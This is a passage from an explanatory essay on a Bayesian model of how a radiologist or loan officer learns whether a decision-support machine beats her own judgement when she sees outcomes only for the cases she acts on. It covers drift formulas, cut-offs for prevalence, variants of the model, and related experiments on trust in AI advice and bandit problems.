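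A radiologist who always follows the machine tests only the masses it flags. With the better machine, these include 180 cancers and 80 false alarms. The cancers add 73 to her log-odds that the machine is better than she is, and the false alarms subtract 111. The drift is −0.038 per case, so she becomes more and more convinced that the machine is worse than she is, even though it is better.

She has left out the 740 masses that the machine didn't flag, though she has made no mistake about any single mass. The machine was right not to flag 720 of them and wrong about the other 20. These masses contain most of the evidence in the better machine's favour, but she never checks them. If she could see the truth about all 740, they would add about 264 to her log-odds. Subtracting the 38 lost on the flagged masses leaves +226, which matches the drift of +0.23 per mass for a radiologist who sees everything.

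One false alarm cancels 3.42 confirmed flags in this example, since 1.39 is 3.42 times 0.41. A machine that the supervisor always follows will therefore gain her trust only if it finds more than 3.42 true cases for every false alarm. The better machine finds only 2.25 when prevalence is 20%. Its ratio of true cases to false alarms rises with prevalence, because there are more true cases to find and fewer healthy people to flag wrongly.

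The general formula for the drift, if α and β are the accuracies of the machine she actually has, is

drift = p·α·G − (1 − p)·(1 − β)·F

where G = ln(α_B ÷ α_W) is the gain from a confirmed flag and F = ln[(1 − β_W) ÷ (1 − β_B)] is the loss from a false alarm. Setting the drift to zero for each type of machine gives two cut-offs for prevalence:

p_B = (1 − β_B)·F ÷ [α_B·G + (1 − β_B)·F]

p_W = (1 − β_W)·F ÷ [α_W·G + (1 − β_W)·F]

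In the example, p_B is about 0.275 and p_W is about 0.695. The better machine always has the lower cut-off because it finds more true cases per false alarm at any prevalence.

A supervisor who always follows the machine concludes that it is worse if p is below p_B and better if p is above p_W, whichever type she has. She reaches the right answer about both types only if p is between the two cut-offs. If p is exactly at the cut-off for the machine she has, the drift is zero and her belief fluctuates without settling.

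These formulas depend only on the two kinds of machine the supervisor might have, not on her own skill or threshold. If the better machine were right 95% of the time instead of 90%, p_B would fall to about 19%, and at 20% prevalence the drift would be barely positive. A positive drift is much harder to get when the condition is rare. If the better machine kept its 90% sensitivity but had a specificity of 99.9%, with the worse machine unchanged, its cut-off would still be about 1.6%. At 1% prevalence the drift would therefore be negative even for this machine, because each of its rare false alarms would be strong evidence that the machine is the worse one.

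### When belief decides whom she follows

In the full model, the supervisor follows her own judgment while her belief in the machine is low and switches to following the machine when that belief is high. When r differs from p, there is also a middle range where she acts either only if both her judgment and the machine's are positive, or if at least one is. Her long-run belief depends on the drift at the low and high ends.

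| Machine she has | Prevalence | Drift while she follows herself | Drift while she follows the machine | Her belief in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | p at or below p_B (example: 0.20) | up (+0.072) | down (−0.038), or zero at p_B | never settles |
| Better | p above p_B (example: 0.75) | up (+0.147) | up (+0.239) | certain that it is better, correctly |
| Worse | p at or below p_W (example: 0.20) | down (−0.100) | down (−0.395), or zero at p_W | certain that it is worse, correctly |
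| Worse | p above p_W (example: 0.75) | down (−0.202) | up (+0.044) | certain that it is worse or certain that it is better, by chance |

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove this in two theorems, one for each type of machine. They treat her log-odds as a random walk, which moves up or down by a random step at each case and whose drift depends on its current value.

If the drift is upwards at both ends, the walk goes to infinity and her belief goes to 1. This holds even if the drift is negative in the middle range, because that range is finite. A long enough run of confirmed successes will eventually carry the walk through it, and each time the walk comes out at the top, it has some chance of never coming back down. The same argument with the directions reversed shows that she learns the truth about a worse machine when prevalence is at or below p_W.

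With a better machine and low prevalence, the walk drifts up when it is below the middle and down when it is above. It therefore can't drift off in either direction, and it crosses the middle infinitely often. Johannes Kemperman studied such walks in 1974, calling them oscillating random walks. For a walk on the integers that moves up when below zero and down when above, *The oscillating random walk on ℤ* (2022) proves a necessary and sufficient condition for it to keep returning.

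With a worse machine and high prevalence, the walk drifts away from the middle on both sides. Whichever side of the threshold it is on, there is some chance that it never crosses back. The probability of each further crossing is therefore below a fixed number less than one. The chance of many crossings shrinks geometrically with their number, so the walk eventually makes its last one and then moves towards certainty on the side where it ended up.

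A supervisor who can overrule the machine is sure to learn whether it is good or bad over the same range as one who always follows it, from just above p_B up to p_W. Outside that range, being able to overrule it helps her only partly. If the machine is good, she stays undecided instead of becoming certain that it is bad. She also has some chance of finding out that a bad machine is bad, while a supervisor who always follows it has none.

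### Hesitating for ever

According to the abstract of de Véricourt and Gurkan, a supervisor whose machine is better than she is "hesitates forever" when prevalence is low. She keeps overruling the machine but never stops considering its advice.

While her belief is below 2/3, the radiologist with p = r = 0.2 tests the masses that she herself finds suspicious. The better machine is right about nine in ten of them, so the drift is +0.072 and she comes to trust it. Once her belief passes 2/3, she tests the masses that the machine flags. She then sees its false alarms but not the masses it correctly leaves unflagged, so the drift is −0.038 and her trust declines. Her belief can still pass 99%, and will do so repeatedly if she continues long enough. From 99%, the drift takes about a hundred masses, on average, to bring her belief back down to 2/3.

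Her belief never settles, but the share of time it spends on each side of 2/3 approaches a fixed value. Her log-odds neither climb nor fall without limit, so the upward and downward drifts must cancel in the long run. They cancel if she follows the machine about 66% of the time and her own judgment about 34% of the time. She therefore keeps overruling the machine in about a third of their disagreements indefinitely.

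In 1,000 cases, the machine alone would make 100 wrong decisions and the radiologist alone would make 200. Because she goes back and forth between relying on the machine and relying on herself, she makes about 134. That is far fewer than she would make without the machine, but about 34 more than if she had adopted it on the first day and kept using it.

In this model, a doctor who knew which type of machine she had would gain nothing by switching between its judgment and her own. A manager who saw her follow the machine in some cases and overrule it in others could easily misread the pattern, because people usually explain it by complementary strengths, meaning that the doctor and the machine each have information the other lacks. De Véricourt and Gurkan offer their model as a new explanation of why humans and machines continue to share decisions. It shows that shared decisions are poor evidence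 of complementary strengths, but not that such strengths are rare in practice.

A more skilled radiologist would still hesitate. If she were right 85% of the time, she would follow the machine only once her belief reached 83%, and above that point her belief would still fall on average.

### Settling on the wrong answer

High prevalence is easier to picture in a bank. For a loan officer, acting means granting the loan, and a case calls for action if the applicant would repay. Suppose 750 of every 1,000 applicants would repay, and she lends when the probability of repayment is at least 75%, because a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns. Her accuracy is 80% as before, and she uses the worse program, which is right 60% of the time.

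While she follows her own judgement, she grants 650 of every 1,000 loan applications. The program is right on 390 of these and wrong on 260, which gives a drift of −0.202, so she quickly learns that the program is no good.

If she already follows the program, she grants the 550 loans it recommends. Of these borrowers, 450 repay and 100 default. That is 4.5 repayments per default, more than the 3.42 needed to gain her trust, so the drift is +0.044. On the program's advice she also turns away 300 people who would have repaid, and she would drop the program at once if she knew about those errors.

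Her early luck therefore matters a great deal. If the program is right about the first two loans she grants, her belief rises from 50% to 69% and she starts following it. If it is wrong about the first one, her belief drops to 20%, and the chance that it will ever rise above 2/3 is at most one in eight. (If the program is worse than she is, her odds stay the same on average for as long as she follows her own judgment. Going from 1:4 to at least 2:1 requires an eightfold increase, which can happen at most one time in eight.) Two equally skilled and equally rational loan officers can reach opposite conclusions about the same program.

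The theorem shows only that wrong certainty has a positive probability, but in this example that probability is far from negligible. A standard bound for random walks shows that once the officer's belief in the worse program has reached 90%, the chance that it never falls back to 2/3 is at least 36%. At 99%, the chance is at least 69%. If her belief never falls back, she will make 400 wrong decisions in 1,000, instead of the 200 she would have made without any program.

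A court can be in the same position as the bank. A judge learns how a defendant would behave only by releasing them, so release counts as acting in the model, and p becomes the share of defendants who would return to court and commit no new crime. If that share is high, a judge who follows a poor formula will see most of the people they release behave well, but won't find out which detentions were needless. A court or bank that deals mostly with reliable people is more likely to overrate a bad machine, while a low-prevalence clinic is more likely to underrate a good one.

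### The same pattern in pricing

Economists have found the same kinds of behaviour in decision makers who don't supervise machines. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies someone who chooses between two actions and weighs two theories of how well each action pays. Both theories may be false. If the two theories imply different best actions, the outcome depends on which theory each action's results support.

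A situation is self-confirming if each action produces evidence for the theory that recommends it. The decision maker eventually becomes certain of one theory, but chance determines which, as happens to the loan officer with a worse program. A situation is self-defeating if each action produces evidence against the theory that recommends it. Belief then fluctuates forever, as it does for the radiologist with a better machine. If both actions produce evidence for the same theory, belief converges on that theory from any starting point.

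One of their examples is a monopolist choosing between a high and a low price. He has two theories, one that demand is strong, which would make the high price better, and one that demand is weak, which would make the low price better. Suppose both theories underestimate how much customers care about price. Then at the high price he can sell less than either theory predicts, which is evidence for weak demand, so he lowers the price. At the low price he can sell more than either predicts, which is evidence for strong demand, so he raises it again. If both theories instead overestimate how much customers care about price, he settles on one price permanently, possibly the wrong one.

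Dai and colleagues derive their results for Thompson sampling, a method that picks a theory at random in proportion to its current probability and then acts as if it were true. A supervisor may not do that, since it would sometimes mean treating a patient according to the theory she thinks less likely. But Dai and colleagues report that the classification also holds for other ways of acting on beliefs, because it depends only on which theory each action's evidence favors. The monopolist goes wrong by considering only false theories, while the supervisor has the true theory among her two but leaves out part of the evidence. In both cases, Gibbs' inequality no longer guarantees that beliefs move toward the truth on average.

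### What an outsider can infer

People who study why experts overrule machines often blame algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better. In the ESMT Berlin press release, de Véricourt argues that mistrust may not be the only reason. The radiologist in the example has no prejudice against machines and weighs every confirmed case exactly as Bayes' rule requires, yet she still overrules a better machine forever.

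An outsider can learn from her behaviour whether the machine is better, even when she doesn't know herself. In this model, her belief fails to settle only if the machine is better, and it settles on rejection only if the machine is worse. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which appears in the same journal issue as the paper, suggests that prolonged uncertainty is a sign of a better machine and persistent overriding is a sign of a worse one. A hospital whose radiologists still argue about a program after several years might take that as evidence in the program's favour.

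The editors add that a team's unanimous belief in the machine is also a sign that the machine is better, because several supervisors are unlikely to all be wrongly convinced. If each of five loan officers has a one-in-five chance of becoming certain that a worse program is better, all five will do so about once in 3,000 times. But this works only if they learn from separate cases. If the officers pool their loan files, they will all reach the same belief, so their agreement adds no evidence. A team that unanimously rejects the machine probably has a worse one.

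These inferences are weaker in practice than in the theorems, which describe what happens after infinitely many cases. If the worse program were in use at a bank where 65% of applicants would repay, just below p_W, the drift while an officer followed it would be only −0.036. An officer who had become 99% confident in the program by luck would take over a hundred applications, on average, to get back down to 2/3, and anyone watching her in the meantime would see what looked like growing confidence in a good program. Rejection is a reliable sign of a worse machine only if the supervisor weighs its errors fairly, because a supervisor who mistrusts the machine enough can end up rejecting a better one. Using the cut-offs also requires knowing how accurate the two types of machine are, and a hospital that knew that much about its own program would not need to guess its quality from its radiologists'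 behaviour.

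## What changes when unconfirmed cases are counted, and whether people count them

A radiologist who follows the better machine loses confidence in it because she doesn't count the masses she never biopsied. But she knows that the machine didn't flag those masses, and she knows what she thought of them herself. If she uses this information correctly, she will learn which machine she has without ordering any extra biopsies.

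### What an untested mass still reveals

At 20% prevalence, the better machine flags 260 masses in 1,000 and the worse one flags 440. A radiologist who never learned the outcome of any case could make a good guess at which machine she had by counting flags. She could do slightly better by comparing the machine's answers with her own.

| Her view of the mass | Machine's answer | Expected in 1,000 with the better machine | Expected in 1,000 with the worse machine | Change in her log-odds if she leaves it untested |
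|---|---|---|---|---|
| suspicious | not flagged | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| harmless | not flagged | 580 | 400 | +0.37 |
| harmless | flagged | 100 | 280 | −1.03 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the better machine's figure to the worse machine's. Each figure is the sum of the probabilities of the different ways a pair of answers can arise. For example, the probability that both judges consider a mass harmless is p(1 − α_H)(1 − α) + (1 − p)β_Hβ, where α and β are the machine's sensitivity and specificity. The first term covers cancers that both miss, and the second covers harmless masses that both judge correctly.

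While she follows the better machine, the 260 flagged masses still take 38 off her log-odds, but the 580 masses that she and the machine both consider harmless now add about 215. The 160 that she finds suspicious and the machine does not flag add nothing, since she would expect 160 of them with either machine. Her drift goes from −0.038 to about +0.178 per case, not far below the +0.23 she would get if she learned the truth every time. With the worse machine, the masses that both consider harmless also count in its favour, but there are only 400 of them. They add 149 while the flagged masses subtract 395, so her drift is about −0.25 per case, which again moves her toward the truth.

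The last row of the table matters only while she follows her own judgement, because only then does she leave a flagged mass untested. Her drift is then about +0.19 with the better machine and −0.24 with the worse one. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove in their appendix (Proposition 1) that a supervisor who counts untested cases always learns which type of machine she has, whatever the prevalence. Gibbs' inequality applies again because the probabilities of all the outcomes she counts now add up to one.

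The original supervisor's mistake is to count only flagged masses. The worse machine flags 44% of masses and the better machine 26%, so each flag is itself evidence for the worse machine and lowers her log-odds that the machine is the better one by 0.53. She should raise those log-odds each time the machine leaves a mass unflagged, but she never does. If the two candidate machines flagged equally often, neither adjustment would be needed, and the biopsies alone would lead her to the truth.

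This suggests a simpler repair for a radiologist who follows the machine. She can ignore the unflagged masses if she also stops treating the flag itself as evidence and considers only how the flagged masses turn out. She has the better machine if 69% of them are cancers and the worse one if 27% are. Each confirmed cancer then adds 0.93 to her log-odds of having the better machine, and each false alarm subtracts 0.86, for a drift of about +0.10 with the better machine and −0.16 with the worse. She still learns, but more slowly than if she used all the evidence.

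### How much attention is enough

Few people would do this arithmetic in full, so De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider a supervisor who gives unconfirmed cases a fraction ε of their proper weight. Setting ε to zero gives the forgetful supervisor of the main model, and setting it to one gives the full updater.

Theorem 8 shows that giving unconfirmed cases partial weight can be enough. In the radiologist's case, the unconfirmed masses contribute +0.216 per case at full weight and have to outweigh −0.038, so she becomes certain that she has the better machine if she gives them a weight above about 0.18, and otherwise hesitates forever. For the loan officer with the worse program and 75% prevalence, confirmed loans give a drift of +0.044 towards the wrong answer and refused applicants give −0.241 at full weight, so she avoids false certainty if she gives the refused applicants a weight of at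 least about 0.18.

Both failures therefore occur only if the supervisor ignores the unconfirmed cases almost completely. But a weight just above the break-even is of little practical use, because learning is so slow. At a weight of 0.25, the radiologist's drift is only +0.016, and she would need nearly 300 masses to go from 50% to 99% belief, compared with about 26 at full weight.

### What she has to know

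To count an untested mass, the radiologist must know how often each candidate machine would give the answer she received, which depends on the prevalence, her own accuracy and the accuracy of both candidates. To count a biopsied mass, she needs only the accuracy of the two candidates, because the biopsy shows whether there was a cancer. The evidence from untested masses therefore depends more on outside figures, and selective verification makes prevalence and her own sensitivity hard to measure in her own clinic.

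Errors in these figures can make things worse. Suppose the vendor has set the program to flag sparingly, so that it catches only 30% of cancers and leaves 90% of harmless masses unflagged. In 1,000 masses, it misses 140 cancers and raises 80 false alarms. If the action threshold is 20%, as in the last part of the example, a missed cancer counts as much as four needless biopsies, and this program does the same amount of harm as the worse machine in the table. But it is neither of the two machines she has in mind, and it rarely flags anything, like the better one.

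This program misses seven cancers in ten. A radiologist who counted only her biopsies would reject it, since her drift would be about −0.09 while she followed the program and −0.10 while she followed her own judgment. If she also counted the untested masses at full weight, her drift would be +0.14 and +0.05, and she would wrongly become certain that she had the better program.

The program's agreement with her is a sign of accuracy only if their mistakes are unrelated. A program that had learned from radiologists like her might miss the same subtle cancers. It would then agree with her more often than its accuracy warranted, and she would count it as correct on every cancer they both missed.

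### Mistrust of the machine

Other variants in the paper leave out the unconfirmed cases and change something else about the supervisor. In one, she gives extra weight to her own judgement by taking a weighted average of the probability of cancer implied by her own reading and the probability implied by the machine's answer. Theorem 5 shows that this changes the beliefs at which she switches between herself and the machine, but not where her belief ends up. She still hesitates forever about a good machine when prevalence is low.

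The theorem covers only weights at which she can still be persuaded either way. In the example, the weight on her own reading must be between about 34% and 37%. Below that range she acts on the machine's flags even when she is sure it is the worse one, and above it she acts on her own suspicions even when she is sure the machine is better. Above 78% she follows her own reading in every case, so she learns which machine she has but never uses that knowledge.

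Mistrust can also affect how she learns. In Theorem 6, she multiplies the loss from each of the machine's errors by a number μ greater than one. This can only hurt the radiologist who has the better machine. She hesitates forever if μ is at most 2.63 and becomes certain that she has the worse machine if μ is higher.

At 75% prevalence, however, a moderate bias helps a loan officer. If μ is at least 1.32, her drift is no longer positive while she follows the worse program, so she cannot settle on believing in it. If μ is also at most 2.63, she still recognises the better program. Within this range she reaches the right answer about either program, which an unbiased officer cannot be sure of doing.

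| How the supervisor counts | Better machine, 20% prevalence | Worse machine, 75% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases only | never settles | certain of the right or the wrong answer, by chance |
| Unconfirmed cases as well, at full weight | learns the truth | learns the truth |
| Unconfirmed cases as well, at one-tenth weight | never settles | certain of the right or the wrong answer, by chance |
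| Confirmed cases only, errors counted double | never settles | learns the truth |
| Confirmed cases only, errors counted triple | certain that it is worse, wrongly | learns the truth |

By the same arithmetic, the radiologist would do better to be lenient. If she gave each error between 44% and 66% of its proper weight, her belief would converge to the truth with either machine. The most useful bias therefore depends on prevalence, and someone who knew enough to choose it could just as well count the missing cases.

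### Machines with complementary skills

In the last variant, neither type of machine is simply better than she is. The liberal type catches nearly every cancer but raises many false alarms, so she should act only when she and the machine both find a mass suspicious. The strict type raises few false alarms but misses more cancers, so she should act when either of them finds a mass suspicious. In an invented example, the liberal machine has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%, and the strict one has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%.

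By Theorem 7, a supervisor with the liberal machine always learns that it is liberal. If she has the strict machine and prevalence is low, she also becomes certain that it is liberal. This is a worse failure than any in the main model, where she either hesitates or has some chance of being right. With the figures above and an action threshold equal to prevalence, it happens when prevalence is about 13% or lower. At higher prevalence, her conclusion depends on chance.

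Once she believes the machine is liberal, she orders a biopsy only if she and the machine both find the mass suspicious, so she tests only masses the machine has flagged. A liberal machine flags more cancers and also more harmless masses, so every biopsy makes her more certain the machine is liberal, whether or not it finds cancer. If the machine is actually strict, at 10% prevalence she would go on to miss 44 of every 100 cancers. The right policy for a strict machine would miss 6 but lead to many more needless biopsies.

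### Whether people fill in the blanks

Psychologists have evidence that people don't simply ignore what they cannot confirm. *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin and colleagues, 2007) reported that receiving feedback on only a biased selection of their decisions did not impair people's later performance. The experience that participants had stored included more than the outcomes they had seen, because they had reconstructed it from their general knowledge of the task.

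Assuming outcomes for unconfirmed cases is different from updating correctly, and whether it helps a supervisor depends on what she assumes. Suppose the radiologist assumes that every mass she leaves alone is harmless, and credits the machine with a success each time it agreed. While she follows the machine, her drift is +0.26 if it is the better one and −0.17 if it is the worse one, so her belief moves in the right direction either way. Her assumption is nearly always right, because 97% of the masses the better machine doesn't flag are harmless. Now suppose a loan officer assumes that everyone she turns away would have defaulted. With the worse program she is usually wrong, because two thirds of the applicants it rejects would have repaid. Her drift while she follows that program rises from +0.04 to +0.23, and she becomes very unlikely to lose a mistaken faith in it that she might otherwise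 have lost.

There is also some evidence that people treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Lu and Yin, who found that people with little feedback judged a model by how often it agreed with them. A supervisor who does this gives some weight to unconfirmed cases and correctly counts agreement in the model's favor. In the example, the radiologist agrees with the better machine 74% of the time and with the worse one 56% of the time. But a program that copied all her answers would always agree with her and be no better than she is.

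Economists have found that people do much worse when the cases they see are a biased selection. In *Endogenous sample selection*, Esponda and Vespa (2018) ran an experiment in which participants' own choices determined what they saw. Participants had enough data to correct for the selection if they understood it. Almost none corrected for it optimally, though their behaviour was far from random.

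In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) had participants learn from other people's investments. A project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22, and each investor saw only one of the dice before deciding. Participants knew these rules, but they saw the outcomes only of past projects that somebody had invested in. Those projects succeeded more often than average because investors tend to invest when their die shows a high number. If investors invested only on an 8 or more, 36% of the visible projects would succeed, compared with 16.5% of all projects.

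The participants relied heavily on the visible projects and became too optimistic. When Barron and colleagues replaced one in three human players with a computer that made no such mistake, the naive players' bias got worse, because the visible projects look better when better investors choose them. In a follow-up experiment, the great majority of participants were at least partly naive. The bias weakened when the process was simpler, and in the first experiment it disappeared when past and present investors' impressions of a project were highly correlated.

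These results are less contradictory than they seem. *Constructivist Coding* used a simple decision task, while Esponda and Vespa's participants had to correct for things they could not observe. People may cope fairly well when they can see why a case went unconfirmed. This favours a supervisor, because she always knows both her own view and the machine's answer. But her task is harder in another way, because she has to judge the accuracy of a source that helps decide which cases she confirms.

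### Mistakes that experience does not correct

Ali, Mihm and colleagues (2021), in *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory*, tested a problem close to the supervisor's. Two players vote for either a gamble or a safe payment, and they get the gamble only if both vote for it. One player already knows how the gamble will turn out. In some rounds the players win or lose together, so the uninformed player should always vote for the gamble and leave the decision to the informed one. In others one player wins what the other loses, and the uninformed player should always vote for the safe payment.

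Players who trust an informed opponent lose money and soon notice their mistake, but those who distrust an informed partner take the safe payment and never see what they gave up. Ali and colleagues therefore showed some participants only their payoff from each round, and showed others what the gamble would have paid as well. When interests were aligned, 63% of those who saw only their payoffs later voted for the gamble, compared with 76% of those who had the full information. When interests were opposed, the extra information made no significant difference (78% and 82% chose correctly every time).

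Failure to understand does not explain most of the participants' mistakes. In another part of the experiment, they knew the rule their computerised partner followed, yet only 43% voted for the gamble in every round with aligned interests. Almost nine in ten could answer questions about each step of the reasoning, and most of those who later made mistakes had answered every question correctly. A radiologist may likewise understand that an untested mass could have been a success for the machine and still not credit the machine with it.

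Full feedback does not always correct a mistake either. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) gave people a problem equivalent to diagnosing a disease with a prevalence of 15%, using a test that is right 80% of the time. After a positive result, the probability of disease is 41%, but many people say 80% because they ignore how rare the disease is. Participants faced the problem 200 times and saw the truth after every round, and their average answer fell from 64% to 54%.

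People who were not given the prevalence and the test's accuracy did better. They had to rely on what they saw, and after 200 rounds their average answer was 46%. Those who had the figures were confident in their wrong answer and paid less attention. When the researchers let participants stop looking at results whenever they liked, only half of those with the figures looked at more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those without them.

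This casts doubt on the remedy in Proposition 1, which requires a supervisor to correctly combine prevalence and accuracy figures, the same figures that misled these participants. However, two simple interventions helped a great deal. Telling people after the first round that their answer was wrong brought the final average down to 43%, and giving them a running table of past results brought it down to 44%. A hospital could similarly give its radiologists a running count of flagged masses that turned out to be cancers and of masses the program left unflagged, next to the numbers they should expect from a good program and a bad one.

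### Experiments with AI advice

Most experiments on people and AI systems are poor tests of whether people can learn how good a system is, because they give people nothing to learn from. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 74 studies from an earlier review. In a typical study, participants made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice and without ever learning the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions in which participants learned the right answers, and only 3 of those 10 looked at how people's use of the AI changed over time.

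Berger and colleagues measured synergy, which is how much better the human and machine performed together than the better of the two did alone, in standard deviations. Without feedback, synergy averaged −0.17, so the pair did worse than its better member alone. With feedback, it averaged +0.12. The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice, with synergy at −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. Explanations seem to do harm when people have no way to check them.

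The evidence is tentative. The 95% interval for the overall effect of feedback runs from just below zero to 0.69, and none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. In three studies with data on individual decisions, participants did move towards the better-performing AI over time if they had informative signals.

Ahn and colleagues asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, and then to revise each prediction after seeing an AI's. They randomly chose which participants would get feedback on what the couples had decided. Feedback increased participants' trust in the AI, measured by how far they moved towards its prediction, more reliably than explanations did, but it hardly improved their accuracy. It led some people to go further than the AI had suggested and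 others to go against it.

When participants relied on the AI and then found that their own first guess was closer, they trusted it much less in the next cases. This sharp fall resembles the mistrust in Theorem 6 but does not by itself show bias. The radiologist in the example uses Bayes' rule, yet she loses more than three times as much trust after an error as she gains after a success. To show that people overweight errors, an experimenter would have to compare their reaction with the correct one, which depends on what they believed about the AI beforehand. Ten scored predictions are also very few for learning how good an adviser is.

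A direct test of de Véricourt and Gurkan's assumption would give all participants the same AI advice over several hundred cases. Half would learn the truth about every case, and the rest only about the cases where they acted. Both groups would then estimate how accurate the AI was, at high and at low prevalence. None of the experiments described here does this. Ahn and colleagues compared complete feedback with no feedback, and Ali and colleagues compared partial with full feedback but told participants how their computerised partner would choose.

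In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 Americans judged from photographs whether people were over 21 and could change their answers after seeing an AI's opinion, which they had no way to check. Participants who had been nearly certain and whom the AI contradicted changed their answers most. Those who had been unsure moved less, which is the opposite of what Bayes' rule implies for a source of fixed accuracy. The half of participants who knew how accurate the AI was showed the same pattern. So even a supervisor who knows exactly how accurate her machine is may not combine its answer with her own in the way the model assumes.

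Doctors may also judge the advice by its appearance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the advice, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

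When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no support for the AI's answer in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source supported the AI kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it. Still, physicians seem to have used citations to judge whether the AI was right, which served them poorly when it was wrong.

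### Other reasons for overruling a machine

Much of the evidence for algorithm aversion comes from people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, reviews field studies of hiring, radiology and pretrial courts in which professionals underused a machine's recommendations. The main explanations in that literature are overconfidence and errors in updating beliefs. These could exist alongside the problem of missing outcomes, and an observer often couldn't tell them apart from it.

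Almog tested a different explanation, that people don't want to be seen relying on a machine. He hired 450 freelance workers to categorise images with the help of an AI and told them an evaluator would choose some of them for a second, better-paid job. Some knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had changed their answer to match the AI's.

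Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible to the evaluator switched to its answer less often (in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%) and were less accurate (76.4% instead of 79.1%). They apparently feared that relying on the AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. Telling them that the evaluator knew about their good record did not help. Their fear had some basis, because when Almog had workers evaluate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

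Because the assignment was random, we can conclude that reputation caused some of the overruling. The effect is modest, and the participants were freelancers on a short job. A radiologist has more reputation to lose, but she also has a patient to think about. If she always follows her own judgement to look confident, she will still learn from her biopsies how good the machine is, so she could keep overruling a machine she privately knows is better.

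Overruling the machine can also be right. The radiologist may have information about the patient that the machine lacks. Or her action threshold may be so low that she should act on any serious suspicion, whether it comes from her or the machine. At the 2% threshold of BI-RADS, she should biopsy a mass that she finds suspicious and the machine does not flag, even if she is quite certain that the machine is more accurate than she is.

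Some of these explanations make different predictions. If reputation is the cause, experts should overrule less when nobody can see how often they do it. If missing outcomes are the cause, experts should overrule a good machine less after learning the truth about all their cases or a random sample of them. The model also predicts that experts will keep overruling a good machine where few cases call for action and eventually stop where most do. Neither aversion nor concern for reputation obviously explains this pattern. A hospital group could look for it by comparing a screening clinic with a clinic for patients who already have symptoms, if both used the same program and it was equally accurate at both.

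## Why even a perfect statistician can get stuck without exploration

The supervisors in the last two sections mostly went wrong because they left out some cases or gave them the wrong weight. A supervisor who counts everything correctly can still reach the wrong answer if she never explores, because she can get some of the evidence only by choosing the option that looks worse.

### Two options and one result

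Suppose a radiologist can either decide each case herself, with the program switched off, or do what the program recommends. Either way, she soon learns whether the decision was right, but not how the other option would have done.

Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds, and with each coin she learns only about the machine she plays. Statisticians usually measure failure by regret, which here means the number of extra errors she makes compared with always choosing the better option. If regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of cases, she has not learned which option is better.

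Long records show that the radiologist is right 80% of the time. The program is right 90% of the time, but she doesn't know that. She tries it on five cases and then uses whichever option has the better record, keeping the program if they tie. The program has about an 8% chance of getting three or fewer right. Its record is then 60% at best, so she switches it off. It decides no more cases, so its record never changes and she never has a reason to try it again.

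A program that passes the trial can still fail later. If it gains one point for each correct answer and loses four for each error, its average is at least 80% exactly when its score is zero or more. The better program gains half a point per case on average, so it is very unlikely to be dropped once its score is high, but early errors can push its score below zero. Including these later failures, she has about a 30% chance of eventually dropping the better program. From then on she makes 200 errors in every 1,000 cases instead of 100.

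She can still get stuck if she uses Bayes' rule instead of a simple average. With a standard (beta) prior that expects the program to be right 80% of the time, she drops it at the same points as before. If she instead starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, she drops it more readily. After four successes in five, her estimate is 5/7, or 71%, so she drops the better program at the end of the trial 41% of the time. Each time, switching it off is the right decision for the next patient, given the evidence she has.

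### Sellers who stop learning

A seller setting prices can get stuck in the same way. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated a seller who doesn't know the demand for his product as a gambler choosing between slot machines. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), Rothschild showed that even a seller who follows the best long-run policy may never learn the demand.

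This is stronger than a result about greedy sellers, because the best long-run policy includes experiments whenever they are worth their cost. But a seller who values later profits less than present ones puts a limited value on information. The same reasoning applies to a supervisor who is free to experiment. Suppose she knows that the experts are right 80% of the time and the program either 90% or 60%, and all later cases together matter to her as much as 100 present ones. If b is her belief that she has the 90% program, one more trial loses her 0.2 − 0.3b correct decisions on average. The most she could gain from it is 0.1 × 100 × b, or 10b. When b is below about 2%, the trial loses more than it could gain. Three errors in a row lower b from 50% to 1.5%. The 90% program has a one in a thousand chance of starting with three errors, so even a supervisor who is free to experiment could give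 up on it for good.

Easley and Kiefer (1988) extended this work in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, showing that under general conditions beliefs always settle, but not always on the truth, and that in some problems the best policy leaves learning incomplete. The radiologist who hesitates forever about a good machine is therefore not a perfect statistician. If she used all her evidence correctly, her belief would settle, though perhaps not on the truth.

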